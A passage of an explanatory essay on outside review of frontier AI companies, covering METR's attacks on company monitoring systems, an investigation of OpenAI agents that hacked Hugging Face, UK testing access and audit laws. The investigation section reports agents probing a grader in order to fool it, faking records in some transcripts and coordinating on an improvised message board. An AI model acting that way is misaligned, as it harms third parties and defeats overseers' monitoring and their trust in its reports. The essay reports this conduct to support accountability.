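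Anthropic's right to veto the review is a more serious weakness. If companies can suppress reviews they dislike, the public will see a flattering selection. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants to limit companies to redacting sensitive information. The companies that participated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) already had no right to approve the report, though METR acknowledges that this pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

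METR also reviews companies' monitoring systems by attacking them, which is harder to reduce to a formality. A company can dispute a reviewer's opinion of its safety argument for years, but a working attack shows it a specific flaw to fix. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported similar results from three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's monitoring, this time with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

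### The investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research into its offices. They planned to stay two days but worked there for six, over three visits, because they told OpenAI that the data they had was incomplete and OpenAI agreed to provide more.

The reviewers started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, including the agents' raw reasoning. To check whether this was enough, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which each was written. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

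The investigation was much narrower than the incident. OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from its last week. The seven agreed questions concerned which models took part, what the agents did and why. They did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its plans for preventing another attack, or how the behavior had arisen in training.

The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI for answers to some of the questions that embarrass it most. Its technical report is frank in places, disclosing that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, that staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board during a hacking test, and that the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. An outsider should judge whether that decision was reasonable, but OpenAI hadn't asked these outsiders to do so.

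The investigators couldn't run the research model that led the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires being able to run every model involved and search the training data, as well as complete transcripts and staff interviews. By that standard, the investigators had good transcripts and useful interviews but lacked some of the most important tools for explaining the models' behavior.

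The investigators also had far more text than three people could read, so they analyzed it with GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model whose copies had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. They saw no specific case of it lying but couldn't rule that out.

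The investigators' account differs from OpenAI's on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host "models, datasets, and solutions" relevant to their tasks, and described the attack as a byproduct of trying to solve the test. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to generate the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked so they could fool it.

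The two accounts overlap, since fooling the grader was a way to pass the test. But a model that studies how people will check its work so it can defeat the check is more worrying than one that steals an answer. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. Outsiders needed to know this because OpenAI's safety plans depend heavily on monitoring what agents do. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out and hadn't agreed to confirm its claims, so their work is not an endorsement of the report.

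OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some details about how the research model was trained and used. They write that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Gujarat's auditors also had to think about being invited back, and refusing a fee doesn't entirely remove that pressure.

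### The model Britain didn't test

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't depend on AI companies for funding or permission to exist, but it does need access to their models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1, 2026, without giving it to the institute first. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that similar American bodies had received access. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the news caused fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models.

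Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. Anthropic declined to comment further. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems first and had applied this policy to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The British side confirmed the request, and the institute's director acknowledged that it lacked access (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

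The White House's request explains Anthropic's decision better than a wish to avoid scrutiny does, especially since American testers had the model. It is still unclear whether the White House made the request before September 1 or whether Anthropic objected. By late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) was describing a second Anthropic model that had not gone to the institute within a month.

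The Trump administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But when a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

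The institute probably has the most independent funding of these reviewers, and it has shown that it can find problems. It developed a jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex in about ten hours, for example. Its independence was of little use in September, because companies submit models voluntarily. A company, or a government that can influence it, can prevent a review by withholding the model, without having to censor the findings.

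### Should the evidence be public?

Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, thinks much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. An auditor needs a definite claim and an accepted way of testing it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay from September, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too general to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Auditing such claims could easily produce the comfort that Power described.

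Cotra would prefer outside investigators to work more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy the methods that work, since they learn about one another's safety practices mostly from public documents. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards. They stand to suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but gain less than company staff from moving fast. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. In this way, publication would do some of what the repeat measurements did in Gujarat.

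There is a good case for keeping some of the evidence confidential. A detailed account of how to evade a company's monitors would help people do it. Companies also share more when they know it won't all become public. OpenAI gave its investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts but let them publish only thirty quotations. If they had seen only what they could publish, they would have learned very little. METR found the missing survey answer at Anthropic through private correspondence.

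Giving outside reviewers confidential access creates a security risk, because each reviewer is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Cotra accepts that some redaction is necessary, and the OpenAI investigators did not publish their own prompts or code, so the disagreement is mostly about how much a reviewer should have to show. A reasonable minimum is to give readers enough evidence to see how the reviewer reached the conclusion and to describe anything important that is missing. METR's criticism of the Anthropic survey meets this standard, because a reader can see why a box marked "below 50%" can't establish a very low risk. Google's reference to unnamed "third party evaluator(s)" in its report on Gemini 3 Pro falls well short.

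### Audits required by law

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement should make it harder for a company to avoid review altogether, but Gujarat's plants were also legally required to have audits, and their auditors still misreported the pollution.

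The Gujarat results suggest that a state could do better by assigning the auditors itself, paying them from a levy on all large developers, and having a second team repeat a sample of their tests. With a handful of developers and few people qualified to test their models, random assignment would be difficult, and the same experts might review the same companies every year. Repeating some of the tests would be easier to arrange and would at least give auditors a reason to be careful.

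Even an honest auditor needs a specific standard to check against. If a company's framework asks only for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, an auditor checking whether the company followed it can do little more than confirm that the right people met to discuss the risk. The leading AI companies have been in talks about a standards body, which could help by setting tests and the criteria for passing them. But the chemical industry also wrote its own standards for Responsible Care, and they included neither pollution targets nor a requirement for outside verification.
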